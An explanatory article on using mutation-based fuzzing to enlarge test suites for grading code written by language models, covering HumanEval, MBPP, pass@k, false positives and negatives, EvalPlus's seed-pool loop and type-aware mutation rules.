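# Mutation-based fuzzing of test inputs for evaluating code written by language models

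## How generated code is tested and what fuzzing is

Mutation-based fuzzing is a software testing method that creates new test inputs by making small, random changes to existing ones. A test input is the value or set of values that a tester gives a program to see what it does. Security researchers mostly use the method to find inputs that crash a program. Machine-learning researchers use it to judge whether programs written by language models are correct. They start with a few valid inputs for a programming task, turn them into hundreds or thousands of new ones, and run every program on all of them. The added inputs catch some of the many wrong programs that pass a handful of hand-written tests.

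### How a code benchmark works

A code benchmark is a collection of programming tasks and a way to grade the answers. The evaluator gives a model the description of a task and samples one or more programs from the model. The evaluator then runs each program on a set of test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A test input and its expected output form a test case, and all the test cases for one task form its test suite. A program counts as solving the task only if it passes every test case. Most benchmarks also include a reference solution for each task, which is a program that the benchmark's makers consider correct.

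*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, to test OpenAI's Codex model. The model receives the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a short description of what the function should do, and has to write the rest. In one task, the function must return a list with every element increased by 1. In another, it must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions. The researchers wrote all the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which could have included solutions to existing problems.

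Chen and colleagues report that HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task, while *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a minimum of 1. Four very simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, raise the second average because their tests compare the program with the reference solution on more than 100 random inputs. Without those four tasks, the average is 7.3.

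MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is larger and has fewer tests per problem. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 tasks from paid contributors with a basic knowledge of Python. Each contributor wrote a short problem statement, a solution and three test cases. The prompt includes all three of the tests that the model's program must pass. Austin and colleagues checked whether models exploited this, and found that programs that passed these tests also passed held-out ones, with occasional exceptions.

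Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, such as one that asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". The researchers checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand. On 100 of these, the share that their model solved rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, so flaws in the tasks had caused some of the earlier failures. Both datasets date from 2021, but researchers were still running experiments on extended versions of them in 2026.

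### Why evaluators run the code

An older way to grade a program is to score how much its text overlaps with that of a reference solution, without running the program. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short sequences of words that two texts share.

Textual similarity to a reference solution can be a misleading measure of whether a program is correct. Two correct programs for the same task may share almost no text, for example if one uses a loop and the other a built-in function, and *CODE-DITING* (2025) describes text-based scores as penalising correct programs that differ from the reference. A wrong program may differ from the reference by a single character, such as "<" in place of "<=", and score close to the maximum. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) notes that translation metrics measure the precision of the wording, whereas code should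 be assessed on its function.

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval programs and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably, with incorrect programs often scoring higher. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports rank correlations between BLEU and functional correctness of 0.11 to 0.48 on HumanEval in four programming languages, where 1 would be perfect agreement. CodeBLEU, a variant that also takes the structure of the code into account, reaches 0.18 to 0.50. Such scores may still help to compare large groups of programs, but they cannot show whether a particular program is correct.

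A formal proof would show that generated code is correct for every possible input. Liu and colleagues considered this approach in 2023 but judged that a verifier for arbitrary programming problems was not feasible, so they relied on tests.

### Scoring several attempts: pass@k

A language model that samples at random will write a different program each time, so one attempt per task says little. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a task. An evaluator could sample exactly k programs and see whether any passes, but the result would vary a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore sample a larger number n, count the number c that pass, and calculate

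pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the possible selections of k programs, and the numerator counts the selections that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that all k programs fail. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 of them pass. There are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, and C(7, 2) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. They show that the simpler calculation 1 − 0.7², which gives 0.51, is biased because it treats the observed pass rate of 0.3 as the model's true rate. They used 200 programs per task (n = 200) and values of k up to 100. The choice of k greatly affects the score.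 Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval tasks with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

The formula's only measure of correctness is c, the number of programs that passed the tests. Suppose one of the three passing programs in the example is wrong. With c = 2 the score would be 1 − 28/45, or about 0.38, so that single wrong verdict raised the score by about 15 percentage points.

### False positives and false negatives

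A false positive is a wrong program that the test suite accepts. A false negative is a correct program that the test suite rejects.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a false positive from HumanEval. The task is to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorts the elements correctly but in the last step converts them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep its elements in order. The result happened to be correct on every HumanEval input for this task, but it is wrong when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

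Wrong programs often passed the tests in early benchmarks. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for programming contests, reports that 30% of the passing programs checked for HumanEval were wrong. The researchers picked 50 tasks that one of their smaller models had "solved" within 200 attempts and read one passing program for each. The figure is rough because it comes from only 50 programs by one model, and it would probably have been higher with more attempts, since each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Newer benchmarks have lower rates. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs for LiveCodeBench. For its own debugging tasks, it reports that 4 of 216 passing programs were wrong, or 1.85%. This rate is likely low partly because a model has fewer ways to go wrong when it repairs a nearly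 correct program than when it writes one from scratch.

False negatives arise when a test has the wrong expected output, uses an input that the task does not allow, or checks for behavior that is not in the task description. They can be far more frequent than false positives if nobody checks the suite. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by language models rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Running each suite on a program known to be correct, and discarding the suite if it rejected that program, lowered the rate to 5% or less but eliminated many suites.

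Those suites rejected most wrong programs because they rejected nearly every program. An evaluator therefore needs two measures. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) defines them using programs that people had submitted to a contest platform. Fidelity is the share of platform-accepted programs that pass the suite, and the kill rate is the share of platform-rejected programs that fail it. One minus fidelity estimates the false negative rate, and one minus the kill rate estimates the false positive rate. These are estimates because the platform's own verdicts may be wrong.

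A program has to pass every test, so a new test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. Adding tests can therefore only lower the false-positive rate and raise the false-negative rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that the false-positive rate fell on 120 of 257 problems with added tests, while on many problems nearly all the correct programs still passed. When programs previously counted as correct began to fail, sometimes the new test was at fault, for instance because it was too slow for a correctness test, and sometimes the program had a real error. On one problem, the new tests removed 26 false positives and failed three programs labeled correct, but manual inspection showed that those labels were wrong.

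The literature uses "false positive" inconsistently. In software testing, a "positive" is often an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) applies the term to a test that fails for reasons unrelated to the bug, and Liu and colleagues similarly apply it to cases where an invalid input makes two programs behave differently. The AlphaCode researchers use it for a wrong program that passes, which makes sense when passing is the positive result.

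### Fuzzing

Fuzzing began as a project that Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, listed for a graduate class in the fall of 1988. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in a journal in 1990) traces the idea to a storm, when one of the three had logged in from home and rain put stray characters on the telephone line, which crashed programs. The three then wrote *fuzz*, a program that produces a stream of random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on several versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities on each version crashed or hung. They counted a utility as successful if it ended normally, and did not check whether its output was correct.

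Random characters make weak test inputs because most programs reject them at once. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* gives the example of a program that accepts web addresses, which must begin with "http://" or "https://". If each character is chosen at random from a set of 96, the chance of producing the seven characters of "http://" is 1 in 96⁷, or about 1 in 75 trillion. The fuzzer would test the code that rejects bad addresses and hardly ever the code that processes valid ones.

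A generation-based fuzzer builds inputs from a model of the input format, such as a grammar. A mutation-based fuzzer needs no such model, because it starts from a valid example, called a seed, and inserts, deletes or alters one or a few characters. Most of the seed stays the same, so the result has a good chance of being valid too. The Fuzzing Book calculates that a fuzzer needs about 11,000 single random changes on average to get from an ordinary "http://" address to one that begins with "https://", which takes a computer very little time. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls the collection of seeds the seed pool, which in some fuzzers grows during the run.

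Fuzzers also differ in how much they observe of the program under test. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the code to work out which inputs lead down which path, which is thorough but slow. A grey-box fuzzer collects some information from each run with little overhead, usually coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran. The standard example is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michal Zalewski wrote at Google and released in 2013. AFL keeps a mutated input for further changes if it reached a part of the program that no earlier input had reached.

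### What changes when the programs come from a model

*Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys tools that use a language model to write or alter inputs for fuzzing compilers, software libraries and network protocols. In benchmark testing, the targets are instead programs written by the model being evaluated.

Checking only for crashes would miss the error in the ChatGPT function that loses the order of a list, because the function runs normally and returns a wrong answer. In testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides that a run has gone wrong, and *Mutation Analysis* (Gopinath, Görz and Groce, 2022) lists several kinds. General fuzzers mostly rely on implicit oracles, which detect problems that would be bad in any program, such as a crash or a memory error. Benchmarks need something closer to a differential oracle, which runs two programs for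 the same task on the same input. If their outputs differ, at least one of the programs is wrong. In a benchmark, one of the two is the reference solution, and the evaluator attributes any difference to an error in the generated code.

Inputs for testing generated code also have to be valid. A benchmark task that asks for the n-th prime number does not state what should happen for n = −3. Two correct programs may disagree there, so a test on that input would only produce false negatives. In contrast, Manès and colleagues define fuzzing by its use of inputs outside the range that a program expects, because a secure program should survive those as well.

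Finally, ordinary fuzzing tests one existing program, and the fuzzer can adapt to that program as it runs. A benchmark needs a single fixed test suite that will catch errors in programs models have not yet written. While building the suite, its developers can observe the reference solution and perhaps some programs from existing models, but not the programs the suite will later test. The suite must also run quickly, because HumanEval at 200 samples per task produces 32,800 programs for each model at each setting, and each program may have to run on every test input. EvalPlus, the framework of Liu and colleagues and the best-known use of mutation-based fuzzing for this purpose, has to meet all these demands.

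### Mutated inputs and program mutants

The word "mutation" has a second meaning in software testing. In mutation testing, also known as mutation analysis, the tester changes the program rather than the inputs. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small bug, such as "<" where "<=" should be. Each copy is a program mutant. A test suite "kills" a program mutant if at least one of its tests gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, and the share of program mutants it kills is a measure of its strength. A mutated input, by contrast, is a test input that a fuzzer has made by changing a seed. Liu and colleagues work with both program mutants and mutated inputs, and call both "mutants".

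Program mutants can be used to measure how good a collection of mutated inputs is. This measure depends on what Gopinath and colleagues call the coupling effect, the idea that tests able to catch simple faults will very probably catch complicated ones too. They regard the effect as well supported for software in general, but a language model can also misread a task altogether, and a program that solves the wrong problem does not look much like a correct program with one symbol changed. Some changes to a program also make no difference to its behaviour, so no test can kill the resulting program mutant, and a perfect suite may still score below 100%. Real incorrect programs written by people or models, such as the rejected contest submissions used to calculate the kill rate in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, avoid the doubt about whether the faults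 are realistic, but a benchmark's makers have to collect them first.

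## The seed pool and the generation loop

EvalPlus builds a test suite for one task at a time. It starts from a small set of valid test inputs, the initial seeds, and an input contract, which is a set of assertions stating what inputs the task allows. The initial seeds fill the seed pool, and repeated mutation then enlarges the pool to about a thousand inputs. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure in words. In pseudocode it looks roughly like this:

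```
pool = the initial seeds that satisfy the input contract
new_inputs = empty list

while new_inputs has fewer than 1,000 members
      and less than one hour has passed:

    seed = random member of pool      # all members equally likely
    candidate = mutate(seed)

    if candidate is already in pool:
        skip to the next round
    if candidate breaks the input contract:
        skip to the next round

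    add candidate to pool             # re-admission
    add candidate to new_inputs
```

One pass through the loop is a round. The finished suite contains the initial seeds and the new inputs. The paper does not list a separate duplicate check, but it counts only unique test cases, so duplicates must be removed at some point. Checking for them first saves time because the program then runs the contract's assertions only on inputs it has not seen.

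The loop does not need expected outputs, which the reference solution supplies later. It also never runs programs written by a model, so it cannot select the inputs that catch errors and instead keeps every valid input.

### Why valid inputs go back into the pool

Re-admission lets small changes add up. The ChatGPT function that sorts the common elements of two lists and then converts them to a set shows why this can matter. HumanEval tests it on three pairs of lists:

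- [4, 3, 2, 8] and []
- [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]
- [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4]

The function passes all three only by luck. The standard Python interpreter keeps a small set in a table with eight slots and normally puts a positive whole number in the slot given by its remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order. The number 8 has remainder 0, so it comes out before them. The function fails when both lists contain 8 and some smaller positive number.

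Suppose a round can only raise or lower one number by 1. Starting from the third pair, the loop can turn the second list into [3, 2, 5], then [3, 2, 6], [3, 2, 7] and [3, 2, 8]. The faulty function gives the right answer on the first three, but returns [8, 2, 3] on the fourth, and the test catches the error. A loop that only changed the original inputs could not reach this error under the same rule, because it is four changes away. EvalPlus can also reach it in fewer changes, because its mutation step can reuse values from other inputs.

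A fuzzer that keeps an input only if it reaches new code would probably discard the intermediate lists, because a correct solution runs the same code for [3, 2, 5], [3, 2, 6] and [3, 2, 7].

### When the loop stops

The loop ends after 1,000 inputs or one hour, whichever comes first. To reach 1,000 inputs within the hour, it needs one every 3.6 seconds, and changing a number or a list takes a tiny fraction of that. So the time limit should matter only for tasks where the loop rejects nearly everything it produces, or where checking an input is slow.

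Many tasks nevertheless ended up with fewer than 1,000 tests. In HumanEval+, the extended benchmark that Liu and colleagues built with this loop, the number of tests per task ranges from 12 to 1,100, with an average of 764.1 and a median of 982.5. The paper does not report how many of the smaller suites hit the time limit and how many lost inputs in later checks. Some tasks may also have few valid inputs to find.

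The loop makes random choices, so a second run would produce a different suite. The EvalPlus repository distributes one fixed set of inputs for each task, so benchmark users all test on the same inputs without running the loop themselves.

### What the description leaves open

The paper does not state how many edits the mutation step makes in one round. If it changes only one element of a list, the new input is very close to its seed. If it makes several edits before the validity check, the input can move further from its seed and pass through invalid intermediate forms that the loop would otherwise reject. Distances in the pool are therefore easier to count in rounds than in single edits.

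In the paper, the selection step picks one random member of the pool per round, but Liu and colleagues' slides for a 2023 conference talk show shorter pseudocode that mutates every member on each pass. The slide version may simply be abbreviated, but the two rules would produce quite different pools.

### How ChatGPT writes the initial seeds

EvalPlus gets its initial seeds from ChatGPT, using three prompts per task. Each prompt contains the reference solution, followed by a few test inputs picked at random from the existing benchmark, and then an instruction. The three instructions, given in a conference poster by Liu and colleagues, are to generate corner-case inputs, difficult inputs and complex inputs. For the common-elements task, the corner-case prompt includes the three pairs of lists above and an instruction to generate more inputs in the same format. The three prompts together yield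 about 30 inputs per task, and EvalPlus then removes any that break the input contract.

The examples mainly show the model what an input looks like. Python functions do not have to declare their argument types, so the code alone may not show whether a function expects, say, a list of numbers or a list of strings. The reference solution shows what the function does and which special cases it handles. Liu and colleagues call this step white-box and the mutation step black-box.

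A model that reads a correct solution can still miss tests that would expose wrong ones. If the correct solution has a branch for empty lists, the model will probably suggest an empty list. But the error in ChatGPT's own function comes from a conversion to a set at the end, which a correct solution need not contain. A correct solution without this conversion gives no reason to test numbers of 8 or more. Mutation can still find such inputs by chance, because it does not require anyone to have thought of the error.

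### What a model can supply that mutation cannot

Some tasks accept only inputs with a particular structure. Liu and colleagues give the example of a palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions, and argue that traditional input generators have great difficulty with such conditions. A random string of seven lowercase letters has a 1 in 17,576 chance of being a palindrome, because the last three letters must match the first three in reverse.

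Starting from a valid palindrome is of limited help. Replacing one letter of "racecar" gives another palindrome only if it is the middle letter. Changing "racecar" to "pacecap" takes two replacements, and the first gives "pacecar", which is not a palindrome. The loop rejects "pacecar" instead of adding it to the pool, so it can't be mutated again. The loop could get from "racecar" to "pacecap" only if a mutation step made both replacements in the same round.

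A model can write "level", "noon" and a one-letter string directly, and each gives the loop a new starting point. The model helps most when mutation has trouble turning one valid input into another. On a task that accepts any list of whole numbers, ordinary mutation can reach nearly every input, so the model mostly saves time by suggesting large, repeated or negative numbers at the start.

Liu and colleagues did not have ChatGPT write all the inputs because querying it would have been too slow and expensive. They used three prompts for each of the 164 tasks, or 492 in total. HumanEval+ has about 125,000 test inputs, so at ten inputs per prompt ChatGPT would have needed some 12,500 prompts to write them all, about 25 times as many. That is still manageable for a benchmark that is built once, but speed and expense matter more for a system that has to produce new tests continually. Asking one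 model for inputs to the same task more than 70 times would probably also produce many repeats, although the paper does not measure this.

### Seeds from existing tests

A benchmark's own tests can also serve as seeds. They already exist in the right format, and no model under evaluation helped write them. The conference slides by Liu and colleagues list these tests among the initial seeds, along with ChatGPT's inputs, whereas the paper describes a pool that starts with ChatGPT's inputs. If the slides are right, a typical HumanEval task starts with about 37 seeds instead of 30. A later method for estimating how often a model's programs are wrong also starts its fuzzing from benchmark tests.

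However, the existing tests are few and similar. In the three pairs of lists above, the first list is always [4, 3, 2, 8] or [5, 3, 2, 8]. It never has a repeated number, a negative number or fewer than four elements. Mutation can eventually produce all of these, but each uses up some of the 1,000 additions, and mutation may never produce a structure that no existing test has.

### Do the seeds favor the model that wrote them?

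Liu and colleagues also evaluated ChatGPT on HumanEval+, where it could have an advantage. If a program written by ChatGPT fails to handle a special case, ChatGPT's test inputs may omit the same case, and the suite will then lack the test that would have caught the error. Another model's programs might fail on cases that ChatGPT's inputs do cover, so the suite would catch a larger share of their errors.

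The published scores show no sign that ChatGPT gained a large advantage from having written the seeds. Liu and colleagues compare it with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, using one program per task from each model. ChatGPT solved 73.2% of the tasks on the original tests and 63.4% on HumanEval+, losing 16 of its 120 passes. WizardCoder-CodeLlama fell from 73.2% to 64.6%, losing 14 of 120, and Phind-CodeLlama fell from 71.3% to 67.1%, losing 7 of 117. ChatGPT thus lost the most passes and fell from a tie for first among the three to last.

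This is weak evidence, because all three models were tested on a suite grown from the same seeds. ChatGPT might have lost 20 tasks on a suite with seeds from another source. The gap between ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama on HumanEval+ is also only two tasks. A direct test would run the loop several times, each time with seeds from a different model, and check whether each model does better on the suite from its own seeds than on the others.

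Any such bias should be weaker if the mutated inputs end up far from ChatGPT's seeds, and stronger if they stay close.

### How far mutated inputs get from their seeds

The released data does not show this directly. The EvalPlus repository lists six fields for each task, including the original and added inputs, but none records which seed an added input came from. The answer can be estimated under two simplifying assumptions: every member of the pool is equally likely to be mutated next, and a mutated input's chance of acceptance does not depend on the seed it descends from. Rejected inputs then do not affect the estimate, because they leave the pool unchanged.

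Let the distance of an input be the number of rounds of mutation that separate it from its initial seed. The seeds themselves have distance 0. Let A(m) be the expected average distance in a pool of m inputs. The loop picks one of them at random, so the expected distance of the pick is A(m), and the new input is one round further away, at A(m) + 1. The average over all m + 1 inputs is then

A(m + 1) = (m × A(m) + A(m) + 1) / (m + 1) = A(m) + 1/(m + 1)

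Each addition raises the average by one divided by the new size of the pool. With s initial seeds, the average starts from 0 at size s, so at size m it is

A(m) = 1/(s + 1) + 1/(s + 2) + … + 1/m = H(m) − H(s)

where H(m) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 30 initial seeds and 1,000 additions, the average distance from a seed is H(1030) − H(30), or about 3.5 rounds, so most inputs stay near a seed. About 10% of the pool is exactly one round away, a little under half is at least four rounds away, and only about 7% is more than six. Getting from [3, 2, 4] to [3, 2, 8] takes four rounds, an ordinary distance in such a pool, but few chains of mutations would raise the same number four times.

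The average grows roughly with the logarithm of m/s, so ten times as many additions raise it by little more than two rounds. Stopping after 500 additions would give 2.9 rounds, and continuing to 10,000 would give only 5.8. A longer run mainly adds more inputs close to the existing seeds.

The number of seeds also has a modest effect on the average number of mutations between a seed and an input descended from it. With 37 seeds, which the slides suggest is typical for a task, the average is 3.3. It would be 4.9 with only HumanEval's seven original tests, and 5.7 with three tests, as in MBPP. Fewer seeds lead to longer lines of descent, but these all start from the same few inputs.

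### Why a few seeds dominate the pool

The same assumptions also determine how evenly the new inputs are spread over the seeds. An input is a descendant of a seed if it was produced from that seed through one or more rounds of mutation. With 1,000 additions and 30 seeds, each seed has about 33 descendants on average.

The actual numbers vary widely around this average because re-admission favors families that grow early. At the start, each seed has a 1/30 chance of being mutated first. In the next round the pool has 31 members, and two of them, that seed and its descendant, belong to the same family. That family now has a 2/31 chance of growing, while every other family has a 1/31 chance, and each time a family grows, its chance of growing again rises. This process is called a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color.

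The standard deviation of the number of descendants, from the usual formula for such an urn, is

√(1000 × 29 × 1030 / (30² × 31)) ≈ 33

which is about as large as the average itself. Half of the seeds have roughly 23 descendants or fewer, and about one in 20 has 100 or more. On average, the largest family contains about 13% of the pool, and the ten largest contain about 69%.

Some seeds have no descendants. The chance that the loop does not pick a given seed is 29/30 in the first round, 30/31 in the second, 31/32 in the third, and so on up to 1028/1029. Multiplying these fractions gives 29/1029, or about 2.8%, because the intermediate terms cancel. With 30 seeds, an average of slightly less than one seed per task has no descendants.

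A seed with no descendants still belongs to the suite, so a corner case generated by ChatGPT does get tested, but the suite lacks variations on it. If the only seed with negative numbers has no descendants, the suite may contain a single test with negative numbers and more than 100 variations on an unremarkable list. The loop has no way to identify which seed is more useful to mutate.

### Where the assumptions fail

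Real tasks depart from this calculation in both directions. If a task requires palindromes, a long palindrome has few valid neighbors, while a string of identical letters has many. For example, "aaaa" is still a palindrome after losing any letter. Families that survive mutation well then grow faster, which makes the pool even more uneven than in the urn model.

Rejecting duplicates has the opposite effect, moving new inputs further from the seeds. Suppose a task takes one positive whole number, such as finding the n-th prime, and a round again only adds or subtracts 1. If the pool already contains every number from 1 to 50, changing 17 gives 16 or 18, both duplicates. The only new valid input is 51, and the loop finds it only if it picks 50 and then adds 1, a chance of 1 in 100 per round. Continuing to 1,000 would take about a million rounds on average. Most of these end at the duplicate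 check and take almost no time, so the loop could plausibly finish within its hour. If the largest seed was 50, the number 1,000 would be 950 successful rounds away from it, far more than the estimate of 3.5.

The estimate is most accurate when each input has many valid neighbors, as with lists of several numbers or longer strings, because the loop then rarely produces the same input twice and the contract rarely rejects one.

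### Other ways to choose the next seed

The simplest alternative is to leave out re-admission and always change one of the initial seeds. Every new input is then one round of changes away from a seed, and the families are nearly equal in size, because a family that grows early is no longer more likely to be picked again. The slides' version, which changes every member of the pool on each pass, doubles the pool each time if all the new inputs are valid. Five passes then turn 30 seeds into 960 inputs, and each seed has exactly 31 descendants.

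A third possibility keeps re-admission but chooses in two stages. The loop would first pick one of the 30 initial seeds at random, then a random member of its family, including the seed itself. Liu and colleagues do not propose this rule, but it shows that re-admission does not have to make families uneven. The table below compares the four rules under the same assumptions as before. Each row is for 1,000 additions, except the row for the five-pass rule, which is for 930.

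| What the loop changes next | Average rounds from an initial seed | Standard deviation of descendants per seed | Chance that a seed has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pool member, at random (the paper) | 3.5 | 33 | 2.8% |
| Initial seeds only, at random | 1.0 | 5.7 | almost 0 |
| Every pool member on each of five passes (the slides) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A random initial seed, then a random member of its family | 3.1 | 5.7 | almost 0 |

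The two-stage rule reduces the average distance by less than half a round but spreads the inputs almost as evenly as a loop without re-admission. It would also put as much effort into an unpromising seed as into a promising one.

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* chapter describes how AFL, a security fuzzer, makes new inputs by either modifying one seed slightly or joining parts of two. A power schedule divides the available time among the seeds. The chapter calls a seed's chance of selection its energy, and the schedule is meant to give more energy to seeds that quickly lead to inputs that run new code. The loop in the EvalPlus paper gives every seed in the pool the same energy throughout.

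For a large program, reaching new code is a useful sign of progress because a fuzzer may run for days and still find parts it has not reached. Many HumanEval solutions are only a few lines long, and 30 varied seeds may well run every line before mutation begins. New coverage would then give the schedule no basis for choosing among seeds. The schedule could instead use family size and favor seeds with few descendants, which is possible for any task and does not require running the reference solution.

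## Changing inputs according to their types

EvalPlus uses type-aware mutation to make a slightly different input from one in the seed pool. It changes each value by a rule for that value's Python type, so an integer stays an integer and a list stays a list. Python stores a type with every value, so this works even if the function under test does not declare its input types.

### The rules for each type

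The table lists the basic rules that Liu and colleagues published, with an invented example of each.

| Type | Possible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole or decimal number | Add or subtract 1 | 4 → 5 |
| Boolean (True or False) | Draw a new value at random | True → False |
| None (Python's "no value") | No change | None → None |
| String | Remove a substring, repeat one, or replace one with a mutated version of itself | "abcd" → "abcbcd" |
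| List | Remove an item, repeat an item, insert a mutated copy of an item, or replace an item with its mutated copy | [3, 7] → [3, 7, 8] |
| Tuple | Convert to a list, mutate, convert back | (3, 7) → (3, 6) |
| Set | Convert to a list, mutate, convert back | {3, 7} → {7} |
| Dictionary | Remove a key and its value, mutate a value, or insert a mutated key with a mutated value | {"a": 1} → {"a": 2} |

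Some of these changes have no effect. A random boolean matches the old one half the time, and repeating an item in a set does nothing because a set holds each item only once. Such rounds do little harm, since the loop discards duplicate inputs.

The string rules never introduce a new character. Starting from "abc", they can produce any string made of those three letters, but never one containing a "d". For example, two repetitions give "abcabcabc", and a few removals then leave "cba". The list rules can't add items to an empty list, because every new item has to be a copy of an existing one. One of HumanEval's tests for the common-elements task consists of [4, 3, 2, 8] and an empty list, which therefore stays empty. EvalPlus can get around both problems with another mechanism, ingredient reuse.

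Decimal numbers keep their fractional part when mutated. On a task that asks for the fractional part of a positive number, every input produced by mutating 3.5 therefore has the answer 0.5, and a program that always returned 0.5 would pass all of these tests.

### Nested values

Lists and dictionaries can contain other lists and dictionaries, so the rules call each other. Suppose an input is a dictionary that maps two names to lists of scores. One possible mutation runs like this:

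```
Mutate({"ann": [3, 5], "bob": []})     dictionary rule: mutate the value of "ann"
    Mutate([3, 5])                     list rule: replace the second item
        Mutate(5)                      number rule: add 1
        returns 6
    returns [3, 6]
returns {"ann": [3, 6], "bob": []}
```

Each mutation call returns a value of the type it received, so mutating a dictionary of lists of numbers produces another dictionary of lists of numbers. Each new list item is a changed copy of an existing one, so a list of numbers can't gain a string.

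Liu and colleagues do not give the probability of each rule. If EvalPlus chose among the rules, keys, items and directions with equal probability, this exact change would occur on average once in 96 attempts. Values deep inside a large structure therefore rarely change.

A value's type also omits much of what the value means. Programmers often use a tuple for a fixed number of parts, such as the two coordinates of a point. The tuple rule can turn the point (3, 7) into (3, 7, 7), which is still a tuple but no longer a point on a plane. EvalPlus relies on the input contract to reject such cases.

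### Why random changes to bytes work badly

The basic mutations in The Fuzzing Book insert or delete a character, or flip a single bit in one. They suit programs that read files or text, but a Python function takes typed values. To mutate those values this way, a fuzzer would have to write each one out as text, change the text, and parse it back into a value.

Flipping bits or deleting characters in the text of an input would mostly produce unusable results. The text "[3, 2, 4]" has nine characters of eight bits each, so there are 72 ways to flip one bit. Only nine of them leave a plain list of three whole numbers, and each of those just swaps one digit for another, such as 3 for 7. The other 63 damage a bracket, comma or space, or turn a digit into something else. Of the nine possible deletions, only removing the 4 gives a new list, [3, 2], because Python allows a trailing comma.

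Python does not check types before running a program, so an input of the wrong type is harder to notice than in a language that does. If a test uses the string "3" instead of the number 3, one correct program for doubling a number might return "33" and another might stop with an error. The test would then reject a correct program.

### The origin in testing logic solvers

The idea of changing inputs according to their types comes from work on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula about numbers, strings or other data is true for some choice of values. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes OpFuzz, a fuzzer that swaps one operator in an existing formula for another of a compatible type.

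One OpFuzz example starts from the formula 2a/a > a × a > 1. OpFuzz can replace ">" with "=" or "<", which also compare numbers and yield true or false, but not with "×", which yields a number where the formula needs a truth value. A solver would reject the resulting formula in a preliminary check, so the test would never reach the code that does the reasoning.

Two swaps turn the example into 2a/a = a/a = 1. This is false for any nonzero a, because the first fraction equals 2. However, the standard language for these formulas allows division by zero to have any value, so a = 0 is a solution. The solver Z3 wrongly reported that none existed. OpFuzz can chain changes like this because every intermediate formula has correct types, much as re-admission lets EvalPlus build on earlier mutated inputs.

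Winterer and colleagues ran OpFuzz on Z3 and another solver, CVC4, for a year and reported 1,092 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 819 and fixed 685. Of the confirmed bugs, 184 were soundness bugs, in which a solver gives a wrong answer about whether a formula can be true. The researchers found these with a differential oracle, which compares the two solvers' answers.

OpFuzz keeps the numbers and the overall shape of a formula, so each seed has a limited number of variants. *Generative type-aware mutation for testing SMT solvers* (Park, Winterer and colleagues, 2021) introduces TypeFuzz, which removes this limit by generating new expressions to put into a formula. The conference abstract reports over 237 bugs, 189 of them confirmed.

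These results are good evidence for keeping types intact when a program rejects badly typed inputs early. They are weaker evidence about the particular changes in EvalPlus, which alters data instead of operators. The chance that adding 1 to a number will expose an error in generated code depends on which errors language models make.

### Reusing fragments of other inputs

EvalPlus also collects pieces of data from inputs and reuses them in later mutations. Liu and colleagues call this the ingredient mechanism and credit two earlier fuzzers for it, one of which recombined fragments of program code. They say the mechanism is meant to avoid breaking subtle conditions that a task places on its inputs.

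Suppose a task takes number words, such as "three one five", and sorts them by size. Removing or repeating a few letters usually produces a non-word, such as "thre". If the collection contains "seven" from another input, replacing "three" with it produces another valid input. A fragment that was valid in one input has a fair chance of being valid in another. This depends on how EvalPlus splits strings into fragments, which the paper does not explain. A fragment such as "even" would make the input invalid.

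Reuse can also supply a new letter, fill an empty list, or replace a small number with a large one in a single round. It makes an input more likely to contain the same value twice, which matters for tasks about repeated items, matching items or searching, because two unrelated random values would seldom be equal. Liu and colleagues evaluate EvalPlus as a whole, so how much reuse strengthens the test suites is unknown.

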